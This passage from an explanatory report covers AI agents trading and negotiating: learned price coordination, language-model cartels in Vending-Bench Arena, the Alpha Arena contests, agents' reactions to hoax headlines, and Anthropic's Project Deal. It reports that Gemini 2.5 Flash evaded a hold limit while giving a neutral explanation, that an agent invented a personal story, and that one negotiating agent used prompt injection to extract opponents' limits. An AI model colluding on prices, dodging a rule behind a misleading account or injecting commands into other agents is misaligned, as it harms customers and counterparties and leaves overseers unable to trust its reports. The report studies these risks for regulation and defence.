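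The programs nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, through what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein says these resemble the price triggers in the first study but are more complex. The programs settled on these rules when feedback trading was strong, so a market with better-funded arbitrageurs or fewer trend-followers should be less exposed to this kind of coordination.

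AI agents could also be among the victims. In Ouyang and Sui's experiment, language-model traders raised their forecasts after prices rose, much as feedback investors do. Planning programs could therefore create bubbles that language models buy into.

This would be more dangerous for financial stability than the timid trading in the first study, because the planning programs make prices overshoot and then fall, while timid trading makes prices respond too slowly to news. Both studies used reinforcement-learning programs, so they do not show that a language model told to plan its trades would discover the same scheme.

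### Price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena

Language models can collude more simply, by writing to each other. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, gives models $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business, and scores them only on their final bank balance. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay each other.

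*Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes some of the agents' instructions. Each agent was told that it was competing with the other machines and that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down after a year.

Models from several companies have colluded under such conditions. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel. Accounts of its size differ. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a deal with one rival over bottled water, while the unofficial site Claude World reports that all three competitors joined.

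Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May, still took part in cartels, but less than earlier versions did, and that it also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports worse behavior from Claude Fable 5, which was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate that competitor's prices.

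In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This suggests that Fable 5 forms cartels more often but does not firmly establish it, because with so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

In July, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 against each other. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

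TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined several schemes to coordinate prices. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar deals, including proposals to divide up products or set price floors. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

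Opus 5 did not finish first despite the schemes. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times and some other reports credit Opus 5 with $11,182 in the competition, but that was its average when it ran a business without rivals.

These results come from models whose instructions rewarded only profit and threatened them with shutdown, so they don't measure how often an agent would collude if its owner had also told it to obey competition law. But "maximise profit" is a natural instruction for a business to give, and Opus 5's remark about the Sherman Act suggests that knowing the law is not enough to make a model follow it. The broken truces also support the view that collusion between AI agents is fragile, although even a short-lived cartel can overcharge customers.

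### Agreement and intent in the law

The vending-machine agents left evidence of a kind that competition authorities are used to, e-mails in which one agent proposed a minimum price and another accepted it. The Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and this exchange looks very much like one.

US courts do not generally treat rivals as conspirators just because they watch and respond to each other's prices. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcement focuses on communication or evidence of shared intent because of a common view that people find it hard to sustain collusion without talking. Programs that learn from prices alone can produce the same result as people who collude, without leaving messages for investigators to find. In financial markets, illegal communication is also hard to distinguish from the legitimate communication that helps markets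 work.

Laws on market manipulation often rely on intent instead. US law on futures trading, for example, defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. The planning speculators don't cancel orders or make false statements. Each of their orders is a genuine purchase or sale, and the pattern looks manipulative because of its purpose. Their developers may have asked only for profit, and it is unclear what it would mean for a program to intend anything. European rules rely less on intent, because an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price.

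A common reply is that the law can hold a firm responsible for the algorithm it deploys. A company that lets an agent set its prices should not escape liability just because no employee wrote an incriminating e-mail. US courts have held companies liable for price-fixing by employees who disobeyed instructions, and they could treat software the same way. This would cover most of what happened in Vending-Bench Arena.

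Holding a firm responsible for its program's conduct would not deal with tacit collusion. It only helps if the conduct would be illegal for a person, and watching a rival's prices and responding to them usually isn't. The case for holding the firm responsible is stronger once the firm knows what its program does. If a firm's own tests showed that the program punishes rivals for competing, and the firm kept using it for that reason, a court would have some evidence of intent.

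Recent cases and rules mostly concern firms that share a pricing tool. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, partly because the software used confidential data from competing landlords. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using recent data of this kind. A California law, AB 325, took effect in January 2026 and bans the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Neither the settlement nor the law would clearly cover two firms that train separate programs on public prices. But a senior Justice Department official warned about autonomous collusion in 2025, according to a law-firm note cited in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. The Bank of England has raised the same issue for financial markets.

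The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 a legal ban on pricing algorithms that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. Authorities can't observe a manager's thoughts, but they can test how a program responds to its rivals. As in Dou and colleagues' experiment, they might force one program to deviate for a single period and see whether the other retaliates.

The speculators with a learning bias would pass that test, because they never retaliate. Restricting what programs can remember could prevent price-triggered punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make the learning bias worse. To detect the bias, a regulator would have to know how much a well-trained program would have earned in the same market, and so would need access to the programs themselves. Goldstein points out that researchers do not even have data on which traders use which algorithms.

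## Language models trading with real money, and what false information does to them

In October 2025 the AI research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade in a live cryptocurrency market without human help. The contest, Alpha Arena, tested how well the models trade on accurate data. False data creates a different danger, familiar from older hoaxes, that Wang and Saxena have since measured in language models.

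### The rules of Alpha Arena

According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies at the exchange Hyperliquid. They all aimed to make as much profit as possible and received the same instructions and market figures, but no news.

Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model the latest data and the state of its account. The model could bet on a rise or a fall, hold a position, or close one. It decided how much to bet and borrow. It also had to give a reason, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and an exit plan with prices for taking a profit or cutting a loss. The models had no record of their earlier decisions and could not change the size of an open position.

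Claude could gain or lose a large part of its account on a single trade. On 19 October it bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 each, a $67,000 position in an account worth about $10,300. It kept the position through 443 checks over almost 16 hours, until bitcoin reached Claude's target of $111,000. The trade earned about $1,840 before fees, or 18 per cent of the account. If bitcoin had fallen by 1.5 per cent, to the price at which Claude planned to sell, the trade would have lost about $1,030.

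### Who won and who lost

The first season ended on 3 November after 17 days. The table shows the closing balances that the crypto news site ForkLog reported, next to the returns in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* and *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain*.

| Model | Final balance (ForkLog) | Return (ForkLog) | Return (other reports) |
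|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | −31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | a loss |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% | −45% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | worse than −62% |

The reports name the same two winners but give different figures for the losses, perhaps because they treated open positions differently. By ForkLog's figures, the six models together lost about 30 per cent of their money.

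Nof1's second season, called Season 1.5, ended in early December. Eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four contests, with $10,000 for each contest. In one contest they knew how their rivals were doing, and in another they used high leverage (a lot of borrowed money). Bloomberg reports that the models lost about a third of the money overall and that only six of the 32 results were profitable.

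According to ForkLog, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, announced that Grok 4.20 had gained 12 per cent on average and made money in all four contests. If both counts are right, the other seven models made money in only two of their 28 attempts. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), from late November, still counts only two seasons.

### Trading costs and differences in behaviour

In Nof1's trial runs before the first season, fees affected the results more than anything else, because the models traded too often and took small profits that the fees wiped out. Nof1 changed the instructions to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger bets. It also let the models borrow.

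Traders pay fees on the whole position, including the borrowed part. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of two groups of trading agents, assumes a cost of 0.055 per cent each time an agent opens or closes a position. At that rate, Claude's bitcoin trade would have cost about $75, or 0.7 per cent of its account.

Such costs soon become decisive when an agent trades often. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades in the contest it won, while Qwen made 1,418. If each trade had been worth $10,000 and cost 0.055 per cent of that, Grok would have paid about $870 and Qwen about $7,800.

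The models traded very differently despite identical instructions. In the trial runs, Gemini traded most often and Grok least. Qwen placed the largest bets and reported the highest confidence, while GPT-5 reported the lowest. Nof1 saw no link between confidence and performance in those runs, although Qwen later finished first and GPT-5 last. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, and Bloomberg describes the same preference in the second season, so these habits may be more stable than the rankings.

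Nof1 also found that the models could misread accurate data. When it listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, despite instructions explaining the layout, and so mistook rises for falls. Some models hesitated when Nof1 used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing.

In another test, a rule allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal reasoning contained complaints about the limit. The model then used a different permitted action and went back to holding. It gave a neutral explanation for that action, so a supervisor who read only the explanation would have missed the evasion.

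### Why one short contest cannot separate skill from luck

Suppose a trader has no skill and the account's value typically moves by 8 per cent a day (its standard deviation). Gains and losses partly cancel out, so the typical change over 17 days is 8 × √17, or about 33 per cent. Such a trader would gain 22 per cent or more about one time in four. If six such traders worked independently, at least one would match Qwen's result about four times in five.

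Real skill would take much longer to show. If an account gains μ per cent a day on average and has a standard deviation of σ, its average gain stands out clearly from chance only after about

(2σ / μ)² days.

An average gain of 0.5 per cent a day would be extraordinary, but with a standard deviation of 8 per cent in daily returns, it would take 1,024 trading days to confirm.

The standings changed a lot during the first season. Claude was up 23 per cent on 20 October but finished with a loss of 31 or 42 per cent, depending on the report. DeepSeek led at one point with a gain of 46 per cent, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, and finished with a gain of 5 per cent. Qwen had made 22 trades by 23 October, of which 32 per cent made money, according to ShiZhen AI's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* (2025), so its lead at that point came from just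 seven winning trades.

Grok 4.20's four profits are harder to explain by luck. If the six profits in the second season had fallen at random among the 32 results, the chance of any model making a profit in all four contests would have been only about one in 300. But the contests covered the same two weeks and the same kind of stocks, so one lucky guess about the market could have produced all four profits.

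Nof1 itself warned that early successes might be luck and that its samples were small. Looking only at winners also overstates how well the models trade. Bloomberg cites a blog, Flat Circle, that tracked 11 trading contests between AI models. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two.

Published research has similar weaknesses. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 trading systems that researchers had tested in simulations, on past data or in live markets. Only 47 of the studies explicitly reported transaction costs, and only 50 kept the test period separate from the earlier data used to build the system. Without that separation, a system may seem to predict events that were already in the data used to build it.

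Trading with pretend money also hides costs. Most trades in one of the two groups in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* were simulated. The simulator ignored price impact and closed losing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would. The study also includes 5,035 real-money trades.

The same study gives a rare view outside the laboratory of the risk from many agents sharing one model. In one group, 86 of the 91 agents active on 22 July ran on Qwen3.7-plus, and the other group used a single model throughout.

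### Privately built bots on prediction markets

People with no trading experience can now build a trading agent at home. *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, an April 2026 CNA commentary, was written by a man who studies rivers and snowmelt in Canada and had never traded before. He described what he wanted to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote the software. The platform trades day and night on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. It collects news from websites, Reddit and Twitter, and a language model estimates how likely each event is.

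The platform uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet. If a contract costs *c* and pays 1 when an event happens, and the trader thinks the event has probability *p*, the formula recommends betting this share of the available money:

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens. Under a betting rule meant to manage risk, an agent that puts the event's probability at 60 per cent will bet a third of its money. If a false post raises its estimate to 80 per cent, it will bet two-thirds. The rule can therefore increase the agent's losses when its estimate is wrong.

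The commentary also reports that AI agents operate more than 30 per cent of Polymarket wallets. It attributes this to the analytics platform LayerHub, "based on CoinDesk's data", but gives no date or sample and does not explain how LayerHub identified the agents. It also says that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots, but gives no source. Neither figure can be confirmed from the commentary alone.

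A Polymarket wallet is an account on a public blockchain, so anyone can see its trades but not who is behind them. Analysts can look for signs of automation, such as trading around the clock, reacting within seconds or placing thousands of similar orders. These signs do not show whether a language model or a fixed-rule program made the decisions. If a person approves an agent's suggestions by hand, the account's trading might not look automated.

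The number of wallets can also differ from the number of traders. *Public Trader Identity* (2026), a study of Hyperliquid, where trades are also public, warns that one entity may control several wallets and that one wallet may trade for several people. If one person runs 30 bots with a wallet each, and 70 other people each trade by hand from one wallet, bots operate 30 per cent of the wallets, but only one of the 71 traders (1.4 per cent) uses bots. Neither percentage measures how much money the bots trade.

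The commentary's author fears that thousands of such agents, built on the same few models and unsupervised, could all sell at once. He argues that a bot with $10,000 adds as much to this risk as one with $10 million. This is doubtful because price impact depends on order size. The total stake in Alpha Arena's first season was $60,000, while Hyperliquid averaged $6.6 billion of perpetual-futures trading a day in July 2026. But small accounts can add up, and Wang and Saxena note that the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents by September 2026.

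### The false AP tweet of April 2013

Automated traders reacted to false news long before language models could trade. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within minutes, US shares lost $136 billion, about 1 per cent of their value. They recovered within minutes once the report was known to be false, but investors who had sold near the bottom kept their losses.

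Wang and Saxena blame automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline. Such systems probably explain much of the speed of the fall, but some programs may have reacted only to the falling price, and people sold too. People can also fall for a hoax on their own. In 2000, when far less trading was automated, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

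### Missing safeguards in published trading systems

Wang and Saxena asked whether today's language-model traders would do better. They first rated 15 trading systems described in academic papers, including FinMem, FinRobot, QuantAgent and TradingAgents. More than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have starred, or bookmarked, TradingAgents.

The ratings covered four abilities in a crash: noticing warning signs, reacting quickly, limiting losses and recovering. Of the 60 ratings, 39 gave no credit and none gave full credit. The researchers also rated protection against false information and outside interference. No paper described a system that both recorded where its news came from and checked that news against a second source.

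Most of the systems would also react slowly. TradingAgents took more than four minutes to decide even in its fastest configuration, longer than many of the price falls it would have to respond to.

A paper may leave out a safeguard that the real system has, so the researchers also examined the code of the seven systems that had published it. None of them enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the language model. Two ran code written by the model without isolating it from the rest of the computer, so malicious text in the news feed could affect the computer as well as cause a bad trade. Four saved information for later decisions without checking it, so one false item could influence trades long afterwards. QuantAgent's code lacked the risk-control agent that its paper describes.

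The seven programs are research prototypes, and none can send orders to a broker as published. A firm that connected one to a real account could add its own limits. The broker would also have to apply checks such as those in Rule 15c3-5, but these would probably not stop an investor's agent from selling shares the investor owns.

### How the models reacted to hoaxes

Wang and Saxena tested three newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares of a large US company. The model received recent prices, its profit or loss and sometimes a headline, and had to reply with a single order to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the price movements, wrote one false headline themselves and replayed four real hoaxes.

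| False report | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented headline: regulators are investigating the company's accounts | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release (2000), adapted to the company | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet (2013), with "the President" instead of Obama's name | 4% or less | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | 4% or less | 99% | 90% |
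| Tweet from a fake account of the drug maker Eli Lilly (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the invented headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Luna and DeepSeek behaved much the same when the headline was instead about a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation, and when a more elaborate prompt included summaries from analysts and advice from a risk manager.

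Luna usually said the AP and Pentagon reports needed confirmation, but in most cases it sold on the invented headline, which had no source. Its caution depended on the story, so an owner could not rely on it.

Gemini's results show that testing with famous examples can be misleading. When the AP tweet contained Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. With the name removed, it sold in 96 per cent. It seems to have recognised the old hoax from its training data, which would not include a new hoax, instead of judging whether the report was plausible.

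These reports were plausible news and, unlike a prompt injection, contained no hidden commands to the agent. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would therefore miss them.

The models could not search for a second report or contact the company before answering, which made the test harder. People in the same position might have sold too, but the experiment included no human traders for comparison.

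### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and made a trading decision every four minutes. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100. The researchers counted it as a flash crash if the price fell at least 5 per cent below the shares' value.

When the agents followed DeepSeek's decisions, the false headline about regulators caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 30 per cent with 150 and 92 per cent with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models was used. With 400 agents, the price fell almost 10 per cent on average at its lowest point, and in a typical run it recovered within minutes. The agents' owners lost 5.2 per cent of their holdings compared with investors who did nothing. An attacker who had bet on a fall beforehand would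 have profited at their expense.

The speed of the sales mattered as much as their size. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares in total. When another program in the simulation sold the same number over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6 per cent. The agents' sales all arrived within about four minutes, before the other traders could buy enough.

Spreading out the sales made crashes less likely. When agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in 13 per cent of runs instead of every run. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash. Larger groups still crashed the market in both cases.

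The market was about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock, so these numbers do not apply to the largest companies. When the market was five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to crash it in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the agent accounts Robinhood reported, but the agents would all have to hold the same stock and react to the same report in the same way.

### Which defences worked, and what they cost

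The researchers tested three controls that do not rely on the model's judgement. The table shows the average deepest fall after the false headline with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | How it works | Deepest fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents act on the headline | 9.6% |
| Second source | Agents may act on a headline only if another source confirms it | 0.1% |
| Hard limits | An agent cannot hold more than 300 shares and must stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% |
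| Automatic freeze | An unusually sharp price fall blocks new orders for ten minutes | 1.1% |
| All three | | 0.1% |

Checking for a second source worked best against the headline but did nothing to stop agents selling in response to falling prices. The check also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, for example because one outlet had copied another, the market crashed in 88 per cent of runs. Checking only the source's name would be even weaker. The four replayed hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, and Wang and Saxena think all of them would probably have passed such a check.

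The simulation did not measure the cost of waiting for confirmation. When bad news is true, an agent that waits ten minutes to confirm it may sell at a lower price than traders who acted at once. Owners who want their agents to trade first therefore have a reason to switch the check off.

The hard limits worked because they stopped agents from trading. The common alternative, a stop-loss that automatically sells the position after a 3 per cent loss, turned 400 of 450 shocks into a fall of more than half, because each round of sales triggered more stop-losses.

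The automatic freeze sometimes stopped trading unnecessarily. In an hour without a shock, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive setting reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and still kept price falls close to what they would have been without agents.

Wang and Saxena tested whether stopping agents from selling traps their owners when bad news is true. They lowered the shares' real value by 8 per cent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 10 to 11 per cent below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With the freeze and the limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. But the value fell only once in this test. If a company were heading for bankruptcy, an owner whose agent had stopped trading could lose far more by waiting.

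The simulation also assumes that other traders keep buying whenever shares are cheap, but in 2010 many traders left the market when prices fell fast. Gemini's agents sometimes bought after a fall. A freeze would block those purchases as well as the sales, so it could do harm in a market that depended on agents to buy.

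## Agents that bargain for people: Anthropic's Project Deal

Unlike a share or a bitcoin, a used bicycle has no quoted price, so two agents bargaining over one have to agree on a price themselves. The better bargainer can gain at the other side's expense. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude models bought and sold belongings for the company's employees. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had a weaker model, to see how much worse they would do.

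### How the trial worked

Sixty-nine employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered for Project Deal. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, plus what they earned from sales and minus what they spent. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent.

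The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program chose agents at random and let each one advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language and never consulted their owners. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time. Opus 4.5 was then Anthropic's most capable model, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest.

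| Run | Models | Could participants watch it? | Did people exchange the goods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, with equal probability | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, with equal probability | No | No |
| D | Opus for everyone | No | No |

Participants did not know how the runs differed or which one was real until they had completed a survey about the results.

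In Run A, the agents made 186 deals from over 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $21.50 each. The short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. While two other agents were arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one of them made up a story about moving into a new home. A made-up detail about the condition of an item for sale would have been more serious, and the law on who would bear the loss is unsettled.

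### How two agents divide the gain from a sale

A sale can benefit both sides if the most the buyer would pay is higher than the least the seller would accept. The difference is the surplus, and the price determines how they share it.

A broken folding bike in the trial sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. The owner and the buyer were the same in both sales.

| Result | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
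|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $38 | $8 | $42 | $50 |
| Sale at $55 | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| Sale at $65 | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The stronger agent increases the seller's share of the surplus from 16 to 70 per cent, but the buyer loses the $27 that the seller gains. The total surplus falls only if the agents fail to agree.

What an agent earns for its owner therefore depends on both the price and how often it reaches a deal. A tough agent that gets 70 per cent of the $50 but reaches a deal only half the time earns $17.50 on average. A milder one that gets 45 per cent and reaches a deal 80 per cent of the time earns $18, and the other side's average gain rises from $7.50 to $22.

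### How much the stronger model was worth

To measure the advantage of having Opus, Anthropic compared the prices of the same items across all 782 deals in the four runs. Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Only Runs B and C provide evidence on the difference between the models. Everyone had Opus in Runs A and D, so those runs only helped to establish each item's usual price.

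If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3 per cent of the time for sellers and 1.5 per cent for buyers. Those probabilities imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly $0.25 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. The trial gives fairly good evidence that Opus had an advantage, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

The estimates equal about 13 and 12 per cent of the average deal across all four runs, which was $20.05. This is a better comparison than the Run A average of $21.50, which gives about 12 and 11 per cent, because nobody had Haiku in Run A. In each run, the average person bought just under three items and sold as many, so having the weaker model would cost someone about $14.50, compared with a budget of $100.

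Opus users also completed about two more deals each in Runs B and C, where the average person took part in between five and six deals. This is the most statistically certain result (p = 0.001). Missed deals could hurt people more than bad prices, because people who miss a deal lose its whole surplus. But not every deal is a gain, and the count includes the purchase of the duplicate snowboard.

Some of the more striking figures probably exaggerate the gap. Opus agents sold items to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic found when it compared the same items, so much of it probably reflects different goods. Even the same-item comparison may overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because Opus agents may have been better at finding promising trading partners.

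If everyone switched to Opus, the price advantages would cancel out, because each person's gain comes at someone else's expense. People might still feel they had to pay for the stronger model to avoid being the only ones without it.

### Whether the participants noticed

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Participants were slightly more satisfied with deals by Opus agents, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

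Participants also ranked the results of the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

The survey did not find that people noticed the difference, but its sample was too small to rule out that many did. If 60 per cent of all users preferred the results they got with Opus, a test on 28 people would detect that preference only about one time in seven.

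People would probably still miss the gap. The bike's owner would see a sale at $38, above the example's minimum of $30, and could not know that another agent could have got $65. Survey participants at least saw the results of all four runs, which an ordinary customer would not. An agent's work would be easier to judge if the agent had collected many competing offers.

Most participants said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to check its agents could therefore miss this kind of gap. To find it, the company would have to give different models the same task and compare the prices.

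### Whether it helped to tell an agent to bargain hard

One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to come across to colleagues as nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Sellers with aggressive agents received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic took this into account, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell either. Buyers with aggressive agents paid $0.56 more on average, a difference also well within the range of chance.

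One participant asked his agent to adopt the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it did so throughout, so the agents were not simply ignoring their instructions. But Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

The figures do not fully support that conclusion. For aggressive buyers, the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a confidence interval from about $3.40 less per item to $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as using Opus did, and the trial might not have detected it. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for tough bargaining may have differed from the others in what they owned or wanted. Anthropic itself cites a 2025 study by Alex Imas and two co-authors, which found that instructions did affect how well agents performed.

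### A tournament of written instructions

A competition led by MIT researchers tested instructions on a much larger scale. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had all the agents bargain with each other. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so differences in the results came mainly from the instructions.

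The first version of the paper reports 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later published a version with more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

The agents bargained over a chair's price, a rental contract and a job offer. With the chair, they could only divide a fixed surplus. The other two negotiations involved several issues, so the agents could also increase the surplus. For example, if a parking space is worth $100 a month to a tenant and costs the landlord $20, including it in the contract creates $80 a month for them to share.

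Another language model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and showing understanding) and for dominance (being assertive and competitive). Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents reached deals more often in all kinds of negotiation and earned more points overall in the rental and job cases. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more. The bike example showed the same trade-off between price and the chance of a deal.

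These correlations do not prove that adding friendly phrases to an agent's instructions will improve its results. People who wrote warm instructions may also have known more about negotiation. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

The agent that claimed the most for itself, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question the negotiation author Chris Voss recommends. The opposing agents gave it some of the lowest ratings in the competition, which kept it from winning overall.

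The agent with the best overall results prepared before it made any offers. Its instructions were to work through its goals, its acceptable prices, the other side's likely priorities and several possible strategies, and to keep this analysis from its opponents. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations. Among all agents, it ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and in the 97th for the impression it left on opponents.

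The competition and Project Deal tested different things, which may be why their results on whether instructions matter seem to conflict. Contestants could try out their instructions beforehand and had five days to refine them for the final, while Project Deal's participants mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. Telling an agent to be tough mostly changes its tone, but telling it how to prepare can change which offers it makes and accepts. The competition also had far more negotiations, which made much smaller effects detectable.

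The success of Inject+Voss shows a risk that Project Deal did not test. An agent needs to know its owner's limits, but it must also read messages from an opponent who would profit from learning those limits. If the seller's agent in the bike example learned that the buyer would pay $80, it could refuse anything much lower. Newer models may resist such tricks better than GPT-4o-mini did. But the person who wrote Inject+Voss reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, so the technique may be used outside competitions.

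### Broken budgets and needless overpayment

Agents can also lose money without trickery from the other side. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

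They repeated each negotiation with five different budgets. For a phone with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, the buyer would have $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 or $560. With $560, any deal would break the buyer's budget or make the seller sell below cost, so the agents should walk away.

They did not always do so. The table shows how often some of the models broke their limits overall, across the budget levels.

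| Model | Exceeded the budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The weakest models broke their limits most often, but OpenAI's o3, the strongest bargainer overall, exceeded its budget more often than the much less capable GPT-4o-mini. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are out of date. A firm does not have to rely on the model to stay within budget, because ordinary code can block any payment above the limit.

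Such a check would not catch an agent that overpays but stays within its budget. Several models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budgets were large. Often, the seller had asked for the buyer's budget, the buyer had revealed it despite instructions not to do so unless necessary, and the seller had then based its price on it.

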